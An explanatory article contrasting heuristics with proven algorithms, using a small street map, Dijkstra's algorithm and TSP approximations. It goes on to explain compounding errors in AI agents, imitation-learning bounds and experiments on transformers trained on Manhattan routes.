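# Heuristics and guaranteed algorithms: why approximate reasoning can fail after a small change in the environment

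## Heuristics, algorithms and guarantees

A heuristic is a procedure that often gives a good answer but has no proof that it will. People use heuristics all day (follow the signs for the centre, join the shortest queue), and so do many computer programs. A guaranteed algorithm is a procedure with a proof that every input meeting certain stated conditions gets an output with a certain stated property. The two tend to agree on ordinary inputs, so people can use a heuristic for years and forget that it is one. But even a small change in the environment can make a heuristic fail, as when one closed street makes a reliable set of directions useless.

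The computing sense of "heuristic" goes back to the 1950s. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957), in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, described a program that looked for proofs of theorems in elementary symbolic logic. They ran it as an experiment to learn how anyone or anything solves difficult problems, such as playing chess or understanding English prose. They used "heuristic" to mean a process that may solve a given problem but offers no assurance of doing so. They contrasted this with exhaustive search, which starts from the axioms and lists everything that follows in one step, then in two, and so on until the theorem appears. Exhaustive search will find a proof if one exists, but the number of expressions grows at each step and soon exceeds what any machine could work through. The Logic Theory Machine instead worked backwards from the theorem and tried a few moves that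 looked promising, an approach that was fast when it worked but sometimes failed to find a proof.

The failures of a heuristic program that searches for proofs are visible, because it either produces a valid proof or produces none. A driver who follows a bad rule of thumb gets no such signal until the rule causes a mistake on the road.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee has the same shape. For every input satisfying P, the output satisfies Q. If $f$ is the procedure, then

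$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x) \implies Q(x, f(x)).$$

The precondition P is what must be true of the input, and sometimes of the environment, for the guarantee to apply. For exhaustive proof search, P is "this formula has a proof" and Q is "the output is a proof of it". If the formula has no proof, P is false and the search may run forever.

For example, a small map has four junctions, A, B, C and D, joined by five two-way streets: A–B (length 1), B–D (1), A–C (2), C–D (1) and B–C (2). A driver at A wants the shortest route to D.

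Dijkstra (1959), in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, gave the now-standard method for finding the shortest route through a street network. It keeps a set of settled junctions, whose shortest distances from the start are known, and a frontier of junctions one street beyond them, each with the shortest distance found so far. In each round, it settles the frontier junction with the smallest distance, then checks whether the streets out of that junction give a shorter route to any unsettled junction.

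The search starts at A, with B on the frontier at distance 1 and C at distance 2. B is nearer, so it joins the settled set. The street from B to D puts D on the frontier at distance 2. The street from B to C would reach C at distance 3, which is longer than the 2 already recorded, so the method discards that route. C and D are now tied at 2, and whichever goes first, D is settled at that distance by way of B.

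If X is the frontier junction with the smallest distance, $d$, then $d$ is final because no other route to X can be shorter. Any other route starts among settled junctions and must leave them somewhere. Let Y be the first unsettled junction on it. The part of the route up to Y is at least as long as Y's recorded distance, which is at least $d$ because X had the smallest. The rest of the route, from Y to X, cannot have negative length, so the whole route is at least $d$ long.

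The same argument works in every round. It does not depend on the number of junctions, the layout of the streets, or whether anyone has seen such a town before. Its only assumption about lengths is that the remaining stretch is not negative, so the proof covers every map with non-negative lengths.

Dijkstra's three-page note states its conditions less carefully than a modern textbook would. It assumes that at least one path exists between any two nodes, and notes that a length may depend on the direction of travel. It does not mention negative lengths, presumably because a negative distance is hard to picture, but the algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest path only if no length is negative.

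### Approximate answers with guarantees

Dijkstra's algorithm has an exact guarantee, in which Q is "no route is shorter". For many problems, no known exact method runs in tolerable time. One example is the traveling salesman problem, in which the driver must find the shortest round trip that visits every junction. With four junctions, one can compare all three possible tours, which have lengths 5, 6 and 7 (counting A to D as 2, through B). With forty junctions, there are about $10^{46}$ tours.

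So people use quicker methods. *On the Nearest Neighbor Rule for the Metric Traveling Salesman Problem* (Hougardy and Wilde, 2014) describes one of the most natural, which is to go from each place to the closest one not yet visited. From A the driver goes to B, D, C and then home, for a total of 5. On this map the rule happens to find the best tour.

An approximation algorithm gives an inexact answer that is provably within a stated factor of the best one. The most famous example applies whenever distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third place is never shorter than going direct. Shortest-route distances on a map of two-way streets always obey it. Textbooks credit the method to Nicos Christofides, who presented it in 1976, but van Bevern and Slugina (2020), in *A historical note on the 3/2-approximation algorithm*, found good support for the claim that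 Anatoliy Serdyukov, a recent graduate in Novosibirsk, discovered it independently at about the same time.

The method begins with the shortest set of streets that connects every junction, called a minimum spanning tree. Here that is A–B, B–D and D–C, with total length 3. The tree is never longer than the best tour, because removing one leg of the tour still leaves every junction connected, and the tree is the shortest way to connect them. A driver could follow every tree street twice, skipping junctions already visited, and get home within twice the length of the best tour. Christofides and Serdyukov improved on doubling by pairing up the junctions where an odd number of tree streets meet (here A and C) and joining the pairs with the least total added length.

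That pairing is at most half as long as the best tour. Skipping every junction on the best tour except the odd ones leaves a loop no longer than the tour. Alternate legs of this loop form two different pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as the loop. The tree and pairing together are therefore at most 3/2 as long as the best tour. Every junction now has an even number of connections, so a driver can travel each connection exactly once and return to the start. Skipping repeat visits only shortens this route.

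In the four-junction town, the pairing adds the street A–C, of length 2, which brings the total to 5. Both methods return the same tour, so you can't tell from the tour which method has a proof.

The difference lies in what happens on other maps. For the Christofides–Serdyukov tour the ratio to the best is at most 1.5 for any number of cities. For nearest-neighbour tours, Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1977), in *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved a ceiling that grows with the number of cities $n$:

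$$\frac{\text{nearest-neighbour tour}}{\text{best tour}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For four cities this is 1.5, the same as the other bound. For a thousand it is 5.5, and for a million it is 10.5.

No proof could bring that bound down to a constant, as Hougardy and Wilde show with a simple construction. They lay out cities on a grid two rows deep, with neighbours one unit apart, so that the best tour runs round the grid. The nearest-neighbour rule can skip some cities and have to make long jumps later to reach them. Joining two copies of such a grid gives a larger one on which the rule can do even worse. With 16,378 cities, their formula gives a tour at least 3.25 times as long as the best, and the ratio grows without limit as the grid grows. The construction relies on ties between equally near cities, but moving the cities slightly can remove the ties and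 make the bad tour the only one the rule can produce.

Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich report in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* that the rule still gives acceptable results in computational experiments on points in the plane. But they also prove that when distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality, for every number of cities there is a set of distances that makes the rule return the worst possible tour.

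The terminology in this field is inconsistent. Christofides called his method a "heuristic" in the title of his report, and some textbooks still do. Under the definition used above, it is an approximation algorithm, because a proof bounds its error by a fixed factor. The nearest-neighbour rule also has a proved bound, but it is weak and gets worse as the map grows. It is therefore often more useful to ask exactly what has been proved, and for which inputs, than to ask whether a method has a guarantee.

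A method can also perform much better than its guarantee. In *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020) were the first to prove a ratio below 3/2 for all distances obeying the triangle inequality, with an improvement on the order of $10^{-36}$. Yet they knew of no example on which their algorithm's expected ratio exceeds 4/3. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims to raise the proved improvement to about $2 \times 10^{-30}$. For practical purposes, the guarantee is still 3/2. The 2020 paper also cites a proof that guaranteeing a factor of 123/122 is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it.

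A guarantee can be approximate and hold only with some probability. *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* (Azarmehr and Behnezhad, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest tour without reading most of the distances. For any $n$ points whose distances obey the triangle inequality, the estimate is, with probability at least 2/3, no smaller than the true length and no larger than $(2-\delta)$ times it, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive constant.

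The probability in that theorem comes from the algorithm's own random choices, and it applies to each input separately, including one that an adversary chose to make the algorithm fail. If a 2/3 chance of success is too low, running the algorithm many times with fresh random choices and taking the median estimate can make failure as unlikely as needed. Repetition doesn't help a fixed rule that is wrong about a particular map, because the rule gives the same wrong answer each time.

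### A closed street

If the street between B and D is closed and Dijkstra's algorithm is run again from A, B still settles at distance 1. Its only remaining street onward leads to C. The distance to C through B is 3, but C is already on the frontier at 2, so it settles next at that distance. The street from C then reaches D at distance 3, and the route is A–C–D. The proof still applies because the smaller map also has non-negative lengths.

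Suppose instead that the driver carries a table of three remembered turns towards D: at A go to B, at B go to D, at C go to D. Every entry was correct while all five streets were open, and someone may well have produced the table by running Dijkstra's algorithm and saving the results. After the closure, a driver who follows the table still goes from A to B and then into the barrier.

Correcting the entry at B is not enough. The shortest route from B now goes through C, so the driver would take A–B–C–D, which has length 4, although A–C–D has length 3. The entry at A is also wrong now, even though the closed street does not touch that junction. It still gives a legal turn, so a driver who tested each entry only by checking that the street was open would never find the fault.

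A guarantee helps with only some kinds of change in the environment, so we can't conclude in general that guaranteed algorithms cope with change and heuristics do not.

A change in the environment is easiest to handle when the procedure receives it as new input. The driver reports the closure, the algorithm runs on the corrected map, and its guarantee applies to the new route. A heuristic that takes the map as input may also give a good route, but nobody has proved that it will.

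Things are different when the world changes after the procedure has computed its answer. Dijkstra's algorithm gives A–B–D at eight o'clock, and at five past eight a crew closes B–D. The answer was right for the map that went in, and the theorem is about that map. A driver with a printout of a provably shortest route is now in the same position as the driver with the table. The guarantee becomes useful again only if someone notices the closure and reruns the algorithm. Much of the apparent sturdiness of guaranteed methods comes from this rerunning, and a comparison that allows it to one side and denies it to the other would be unfair. (The preconditions of guaranteed methods can fail in other ways too.)

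Finally, some inputs can become more common without any new kind of input appearing. Suppose roadworks used to close B–D on one day in a hundred and now close it every other day. Dijkstra's algorithm, given each morning's map, is right every day before and after the shift, because its guarantee does not depend on how often each map occurs. The rule "from A, always go to B" was right on 99 days in 100 and is now right on half of them, although neither the rule nor the correct answer for either map has changed.

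### Learned systems and test accuracy

The last case matters most for learned systems, which are programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of from written rules. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in those examples. For a system that learns to give directions, the examples might be the trips that drivers in the town made over the past year. The training distribution would then cover which junctions they started from, where they were going, which streets were open, and how often each combination came up.

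Language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens which really came next in the examples get higher probabilities. In symbols, for a text $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_m$, training tries to make the average of

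$$-\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

as small as possible. Write each trip as a line of text (start, destination, then each junction in turn) and the same procedure produces a model that gives directions.

Suppose that 99 in 100 trips from A to D went through B, that the rest went through C because of a closure, and that the text never mentions closures. The model would get the best possible score on this objective by giving B a probability of 0.99 and C a probability of 0.01. But it could not distinguish days with a closure from days without one, and a driver who took the most likely turn would always go to B. If the text did list each day's closures, training might produce a model that uses them properly, or it might produce one that ignores them, since ignoring them would worsen its score only slightly.

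A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the correct rule on the training distribution but differs from it elsewhere. The rule "go to B" is a shortcut if the examples contain only open days. Testing it on more examples like these cannot distinguish it from the correct rule.

The usual check is test accuracy: set some examples aside, run the trained system on them, and count the fraction that it gets right. The quantity that this fraction estimates is an average over inputs,

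$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\text{ is correct}],$$

where $p(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guarantee has "for every $x$" where this formula has a weighted sum. An input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the system gets it wrong every single time.

Accuracy figures have some value as evidence and can support a probabilistic guarantee. With 10,000 independent test cases from the same distribution, the chance that measured and true accuracy differ by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand, by Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee applies only if future cases come from that distribution, and it covers only accuracy averaged over those cases.

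Averages mislead in the same way for methods that involve no training. *Random Shortest Paths* (2013) proves that nearest-neighbour tours stay, on average, within a constant factor of the best when distances are shortest routes through a network with random edge lengths. The rule still does steadily worse on certain grids as the grids grow, but random networks seldom resemble them.

In the town, where B–D is closed on one day in a hundred, the rule "from A, always go to B" has an accuracy of 99% overall but zero on the days when B–D is closed. A tester who samples 100 independent days has about a 37% chance of seeing no closures and recording a perfect score.

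## Theory: how a small change produces a large failure

In the four-junction town, the rule "from A, always go to B" failed exactly as often as the street B–D was closed. But a failure can be much larger than the change that caused it, and there are four theoretical explanations for this. A small risk can recur many times during a long task. A mistake can put a learned system in situations that its examples never covered. Several rules may fit the examples but give different answers elsewhere. And a change that is tiny by one measure may be huge by another.

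### Many steps

Suppose a trip runs along $L$ streets, and each street carries a probability $q$ of a disturbance, such as a closure or a missed sign. If disturbances are independent and any one of them ruins the trip, the driver arrives with probability

$$(1-q)^L.$$

With $q$ at 1%, the chance is 0.67 for a trip of 40 streets and 0.37 for a trip of 100. It drops below one half at 69 streets.

Most drivers can cope with some disturbances. Let $r$ be the probability of recovery, meaning a return to a correct course. A street now ruins the trip only if a disturbance occurs and the driver fails to recover from it, which has probability $q(1-r)$. The driver arrives with probability

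$$\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^L.$$

With $r$ at 0.9, the success rate is 0.96 for 40 streets and 0.90 for 100. Recovering from nine in ten disturbances has the same effect as making disturbances ten times rarer, so a 400-street trip becomes as safe as a 40-street trip was without recovery. Two procedures with the same error rate can therefore have very different success rates on long routes if one recovers more often than the other.

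The way a driver stores directions affects $r$. A driver who follows a list of turns in order ("left, then second right") can almost never recover, because after one forced turn every later instruction applies to the wrong junction. The table of remembered turns allows more recovery because it has an entry for each junction. If a police officer waves the driver from A towards C, the driver can look up C and carry on to D. Running Dijkstra's algorithm again from the driver's new location gives $r = 1$ as long as the map is correct and some route remains. Without a disturbance, all three methods produce the same trip.

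The formula assumes that $q$ and $r$ stay constant, that disturbances are independent, and that an unrecovered disturbance always causes failure. Researchers have tested assumptions like these on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by choosing actions and reading the results.

Errors at different steps are far from independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the mistakes. On software and computer-use tasks, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of that ratio may come from hard tasks, which would produce many wrong steps even if no error caused the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier errors, because its experimenters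 planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the model was at a given later turn. This also happened with larger models, but not with the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

Clustering does not by itself make error-free runs rarer. If errors still make up 1% of all steps, but each error makes the next step twelve times as likely to be wrong, about 70% of 40-step runs contain no error, slightly more than the 67% under independence. Clustering does make recovery harder, because an agent that has just made an error is more likely to make another while trying to recover.

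Measured recovery rates vary widely, partly because researchers define recovery differently. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite a first mistake, which happened 30.5% of the time. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counts a failed goal as recovered if the agent passes one of the next few checks of that goal. When seven further checks were allowed, the rate fell from 87.9% to 73.0% as the workload grew about sixteenfold, so $r$ was not constant in that experiment, and the share of failures left unrepaired more than doubled. *SecondChance* (2026) is stricter and requires more than correcting the original error for a complete recovery. The best model it tested recovered completely in 16% of runs unaided and in 27% with a repair plan. An agent can also complete the task without recovering. In one of the benchmark's environments, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to complete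 the task left the original error in place.

Among 727 agent runs containing errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a completion rate of 60.0% where the agent recovered from every error, 20.6% where it recovered from none, and 18.0% where it recovered from only some. Some runs therefore succeeded despite an unrecovered error, contrary to the formula, in which any such error is fatal. Runs with partial recovery did no better than runs with none. The comparison is observational, and agents may recover more often on easier tasks.

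Agents often have the information they need to recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Counting every step can also overstate the risk of failure. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and Bei, 2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a language model's text depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. This disputes the common argument that long texts must go wrong because every token carries some risk of error and the risks multiply. If 5% of the tokens in a thousand-token answer carry a 1% risk each and the others carry none, the probability of an error-free answer is 0.61. If all thousand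 carry that risk, the probability is 0.00004. Both calculations use the same formula and differ only in $L$, the number of tokens that carry the risk.

### Unfamiliar states

A learned system has to get its ability to recover from its examples, and examples of competent behaviour contain few mistakes to recover from.

Imitation learning trains a system to copy the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a person or another program. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, the learner is trained to predict the action the expert took in each recorded state (the situation at one step). One measure of success is the error rate $e$, the fraction of the expert's states in which the learner would act differently. Once the learner is in control, its own actions determine which states come next, so it may soon reach states that the expert did not.

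Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $e_t$ be the error rate on the expert's states at step $t$, so that $e$ is the average of the $e_t$. Run the expert and the learner side by side, from the same start and with the same luck. They stay together until they reach a state where they disagree. The chance that this first happens at step $t$ is at most $e_t$, because the expert must also be in that state at step $t$. From then on the error rate is no guide to what the learner will do, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 on each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

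$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2.$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum on the left is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half the final bound. For an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the sum is about 5 lost steps. A learner that made mistakes at the same rate but never strayed from the expert's states would lose only 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first figure to about 20 and doubles the second to 0.2.

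A learner driving on a motorway, for example, can lose this much. The expert always stays on the motorway. The learner copies the expert almost perfectly but takes an exit with probability $e$ at each step, and its examples include none of the roads beyond the exits. If it never finds its way back, it will spend about $eT^2/2$ steps off the motorway on average. A learner that happened to rejoin within a few steps would lose far less. The bound is an upper limit, and we can't tell from the error rate on the expert's states how close to it a learner will come.

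The remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) is to collect examples from the states the learner itself reaches. The method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary cloning. It then lets the learner act, records the states the learner visits, and asks the expert what to do in each one. It adds those answers to all the earlier examples, retrains, and repeats. In the motorway example, if the learner takes a wrong exit during training, the expert supplies the way back, and the next version trains on that answer.

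To see why this can make the growth linear, imagine that the learner drives the first part of a trip and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the learner's. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives afterwards. The later handover then adds at most $u$ times the chance that the learner errs at that step. After $T$ such moves the learner is driving the whole way, and the total extra cost is at most

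$$u\,T\,e',$$

where $e'$ is the learner's error rate on its own states. DAgger's job is to make $e'$ small. The theorem of Ross and colleagues promises that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the learners produced along the way costs no more than the expert plus $uT$ times an error rate, plus a constant. That error rate belongs to the best single rule, among those open to the learner, on all the states that the rounds visited.

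This guarantee requires an expert who is available to label states that no competent driver would get into, a rule available to the learner that fits all those labels well, and a strongly convex training loss. Above all, $u$ must be small. A wrong turn adds a few extra streets to a trip in a town with short blocks, but a much longer detour on a motorway where the next exit is far away. After an irreversible mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

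The $eT^2$ bound takes the error rate $e$ as given and does not cover how small it becomes after $n$ demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that earlier theory was too pessimistic about this. They analysed cloning with the log loss, the same $-\log p$ objective used to train next-token predictors. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that the learner chooses from $K$ candidate rules including the expert's own, and that it applies one rule at every step. Then the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at any point in a trip is of order $\log K/n$, however long the trip is. Disagreement adds at most $T$ to the cost of the trip, so the expected extra cost is of order $T\log K/n$, which is linear in $T$ and requires no further queries to the expert. If the total cost of the task is capped at a fixed amount, as with a proof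 that is either right or wrong, the bound does not depend on $T$ at all. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the expert.

Quadratic growth returns when those conditions fail. This happens if the learner fits a separate rule for each step, and in the worst case it also happens if the expert acts partly at random. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that a tabular learner, which stores a separate answer for every state without generalising between states, cannot in general achieve a loss below order $T^2/n$. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that cannot represent the expert's rule, whose cloning errors also compound quadratically.

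Imitation becomes much harder when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers demonstrations in which noise replaces the expert's intended action with probability $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps. To match the clean expert from recordings alone, a learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. This is the reciprocal of the survival formula, since $(1-\eta)^T$ is the chance that a demonstration contains no noise. With 5% noise and 100 steps, the factor is about 170. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about the states the learner itself visits, the number grows only polynomially with $T$, provided the learner knows the noise level and the kind of noise.

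When the task is steering a robot arm rather than choosing turns at junctions, a learned command almost never equals the expert's exactly. The learner and the expert therefore disagree almost always, and the bounds above, which depend on how often they disagree, do not help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the loss in such tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, so whatever smooth rule it adopts, small errors grow in one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, every learned controller eventually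 did worse than a controller that did nothing.

The theorem covers only imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with no randomness or with randomness that is the same everywhere. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also avoid the problem. Action chunking, a common practice in robotics, can avoid it too. The robot plans several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that a popular explanation, that chunking shortens $T$ by reducing the number of decisions, does not account for its gains on 90 simulated tasks. Robots that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as robots that used chunks.

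Theorems about action chunking often assume that the physical system damps small errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this assumption by injecting small errors into twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracking the resulting deviation. Most measurements were too weak or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it decayed, and replanning after every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. A robot that has copied a human demonstrator's actions may not have copied the corrections the demonstrator makes after seeing an error.

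### Several rules that fit the same examples

A learned system can also fail without having made any earlier mistake, because the training examples didn't determine which rule it should learn. Suppose ten junctions appear in no training trip and each has three exits. There are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to fill in the missing answers, and the resulting rules all get the same score on the training data. A test set from the same distribution, however large, contains none of those junctions either, so it can't distinguish between the rules. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Which rule the system learns depends on its design and the details of the training procedure, and nothing in the examples makes that rule likely to be correct.

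Even a model with no knowledge of the task can score well on a test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with cumulative Connect-4, a game in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows. They play until the grid is full, regardless of any four-in-a-row, so a move is legal whenever its column has room. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 at every turn encodes nothing about the board, yet all its moves are legal until a column fills up.

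On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, 99.3% of all possible states have no full column. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, and all but one of those 1,001 counts leave room for another, so the share is $(1000/1001)^7$. On a board with the usual six rows, the share would be $(6/7)^7$, or 34%. The model has the same gap in both cases, and only the height of the board differs.

The general point rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite automata. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. Street maps and board games fit this description. The theorem implies that if two states remain distinct after merging all states that behave identically, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues show two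 cumulative Connect-4 boards that allow the same next moves and that no sequence shorter than four moves distinguishes. Some sequences distinguish them only at the thirtieth move. A model that fails to distinguish the two boards will look competent on almost any test that checks one move at a time.

They also prove that a model which gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every possible sequence has recovered the whole automaton. But a model that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering it, as cumulative Connect-4 shows. The models they trained on Manhattan taxi trips also almost always named a legal turn without coming close to recovering the underlying automaton.

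Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have enough capacity in theory to track the state exactly. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), which Vafa and colleagues cite, shows that transformers with few layers can in theory represent any finite automaton, and that they can learn to do so if the training data label the state at every step, which ordinary text does not do. (The title uses "shortcut" in a different sense, for a way to reach the right state with fewer layers of computation than there are moves, such as subtracting the blocks walked west from the blocks walked east instead of retracing the walk.) *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so next-token training does not require it to keep a compact, consistent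 record of the current state. It may form one anyway, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

### How to measure a small change

Whether a change is small depends on what is measured. Suppose a city has two halves, each a square grid of ten junctions by ten, joined by a single bridge between the middles of the facing sides. The city has 200 junctions and 361 streets, counting the bridge. Closing the bridge removes only 0.3% of the streets, but it makes every trip between the halves impossible. Those are 20,000 of the 39,800 possible trips from one junction to another, or just over 50%.

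Closing a street next to one of the city's outer corner junctions also removes one street in 361, but it lengthens only the trips between that corner and the nine other junctions along the same edge, or 18 trips counting both directions. Closing the bridge affects over a thousand times as many trips. The average effect of closing a street therefore doesn't predict the effect when someone hostile chooses which street to close.

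For the same reason, the $q$ in the survival formula is the chance that a disturbance lies on the next stretch of the route, rather than the share of streets that are closed. Routes use some streets far more than others. With a second bridge, closing the first would make trips between the halves longer instead of impossible. A driver who could replan would lose some time, but a driver with a fixed list of turns would still end up at the barrier.

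There is one measure by which a small change can never cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the input records everything that the correct answer depends on, and let $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ be the frequencies of input $x$ before and after the change. The accuracy of a fixed rule can then fall by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-p'(x)|,$$

which statisticians call the total variation distance. When roadworks in the four-junction town went from closing B–D on one day in a hundred to closing it every other day, this distance was 0.49, and the accuracy of "from A, always go to B" fell by exactly that much, from 0.99 to 0.50.

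By this measure, permanently closing the bridge in a city where it was always open is the largest possible change, because every map the driver now faces had a frequency of zero before. The change also grows with the length of the task. If disturbances never used to occur and now hit 1% of steps independently, the distribution of single steps has moved by 0.01, but the distribution of whole 40-step trips has moved by 0.33.

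### Telling the mechanisms apart

None of these results can identify which mechanism causes a given system's failures. A success rate does not even show how often an agent makes errors or how often it recovers from them. An agent that finishes 67% of its 40-step tasks might go wrong on 1% of steps and never recover, or go wrong on 10% of steps and recover nine times in ten. The survival formula depends only on the product $q(1-r)$, which is 0.01 in both cases.

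Suppose a model that gives directions breaks down after a forced turn. The turn may have led to a kind of state that its training examples didn't cover, or the model may have relied from the beginning on a shortcut that the turn exposed. Adding trips with forced turns to the training data wouldn't show which explanation is right, even if the breakdowns stopped, because the new examples would both cover those states and rule out any shortcut that fails on them. A more informative test is to bring the original model to the same junction by two different routes, with the same destination, and compare the continuations it allows. A model with a correct internal map would allow the same ones both times.

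## Experiments on models trained to give directions

Vafa and colleagues ran this two-route test on models trained to give directions in Manhattan. The models planned nearly every trip correctly, but they often failed the test, and most of them could no longer find the destination when the experimenters forced them off their chosen route. The model that handled detours best was trained on random routes rather than sensible ones.

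### Learning Manhattan from trips

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between neighbouring intersections as a street. Vafa and colleagues used it to generate three sets of training trips. For shortest-path trips, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 and found the shortest route between them with Dijkstra's algorithm. For noisy shortest-path trips, they first added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, using 50 sets of delays. Random walks don't use the taxi data. Each one starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for a random number of steps, and its destination is wherever it stops.

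Each trip became a line of text with an origin, a destination, one compass direction per intersection (even when the route went straight on) and an end marker. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each set by next-token prediction. The shortest-path model had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the noisy-path and random-walk models had 1.6 billion each.

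All three models did well on pairs of intersections that were not in their training trips. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, meaning that every turn was legal and the route ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But the test pairs were probably similar to pairs in the training data. The shortest-path training set has 2.9 million trips, each with a different origin and destination, which is about one in seven of Manhattan's roughly 21 million possible pairs. Many of the test pairs must therefore have been within a block or two of a training pair.

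When the researchers drew pairs of origins and destinations at random from the whole map, the share of valid routes fell to between 65% and 80%, even though the streets hadn't changed. They had also started sampling turns from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely turn, but this can't explain much of the fall, because sampled routes between the usual kinds of pairs were still valid more than 95% of the time.

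### Two routes to the same corner

The measure for the two-route test is called sequence compression. Vafa and colleagues picked an intersection and a destination at random, and generated two different trips of equal length that both led to that intersection. They then sampled 30 continuations from the model after one trip. The pair failed if the model gave any turn in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other trip.

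Sequence distinction is the opposite check, for trips that end in different states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that some continuation is valid from one state but not the other. For example, a driver may be able to go north from both corner X and corner Y, but then turn east only if they started from X, so "north, east" separates the corners. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model accepts after the trip to X and rejects after the trip to Y. Precision is the share of truly separating continuations among those the model treats as separating.

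An earlier version of the paper gives these scores, where a correct map would get 1.00 throughout:

| Training trips | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 1.00 in the second column is rounded, as no model was perfect. Compression was lower in further runs in the appendix, at about 0.10 for shortest paths and 0.5 for random walks. The random-walk model could nearly always tell different places apart, but it often failed to recognise the same place when it arrived by another route. Its failures show up only over several turns, and it scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn.

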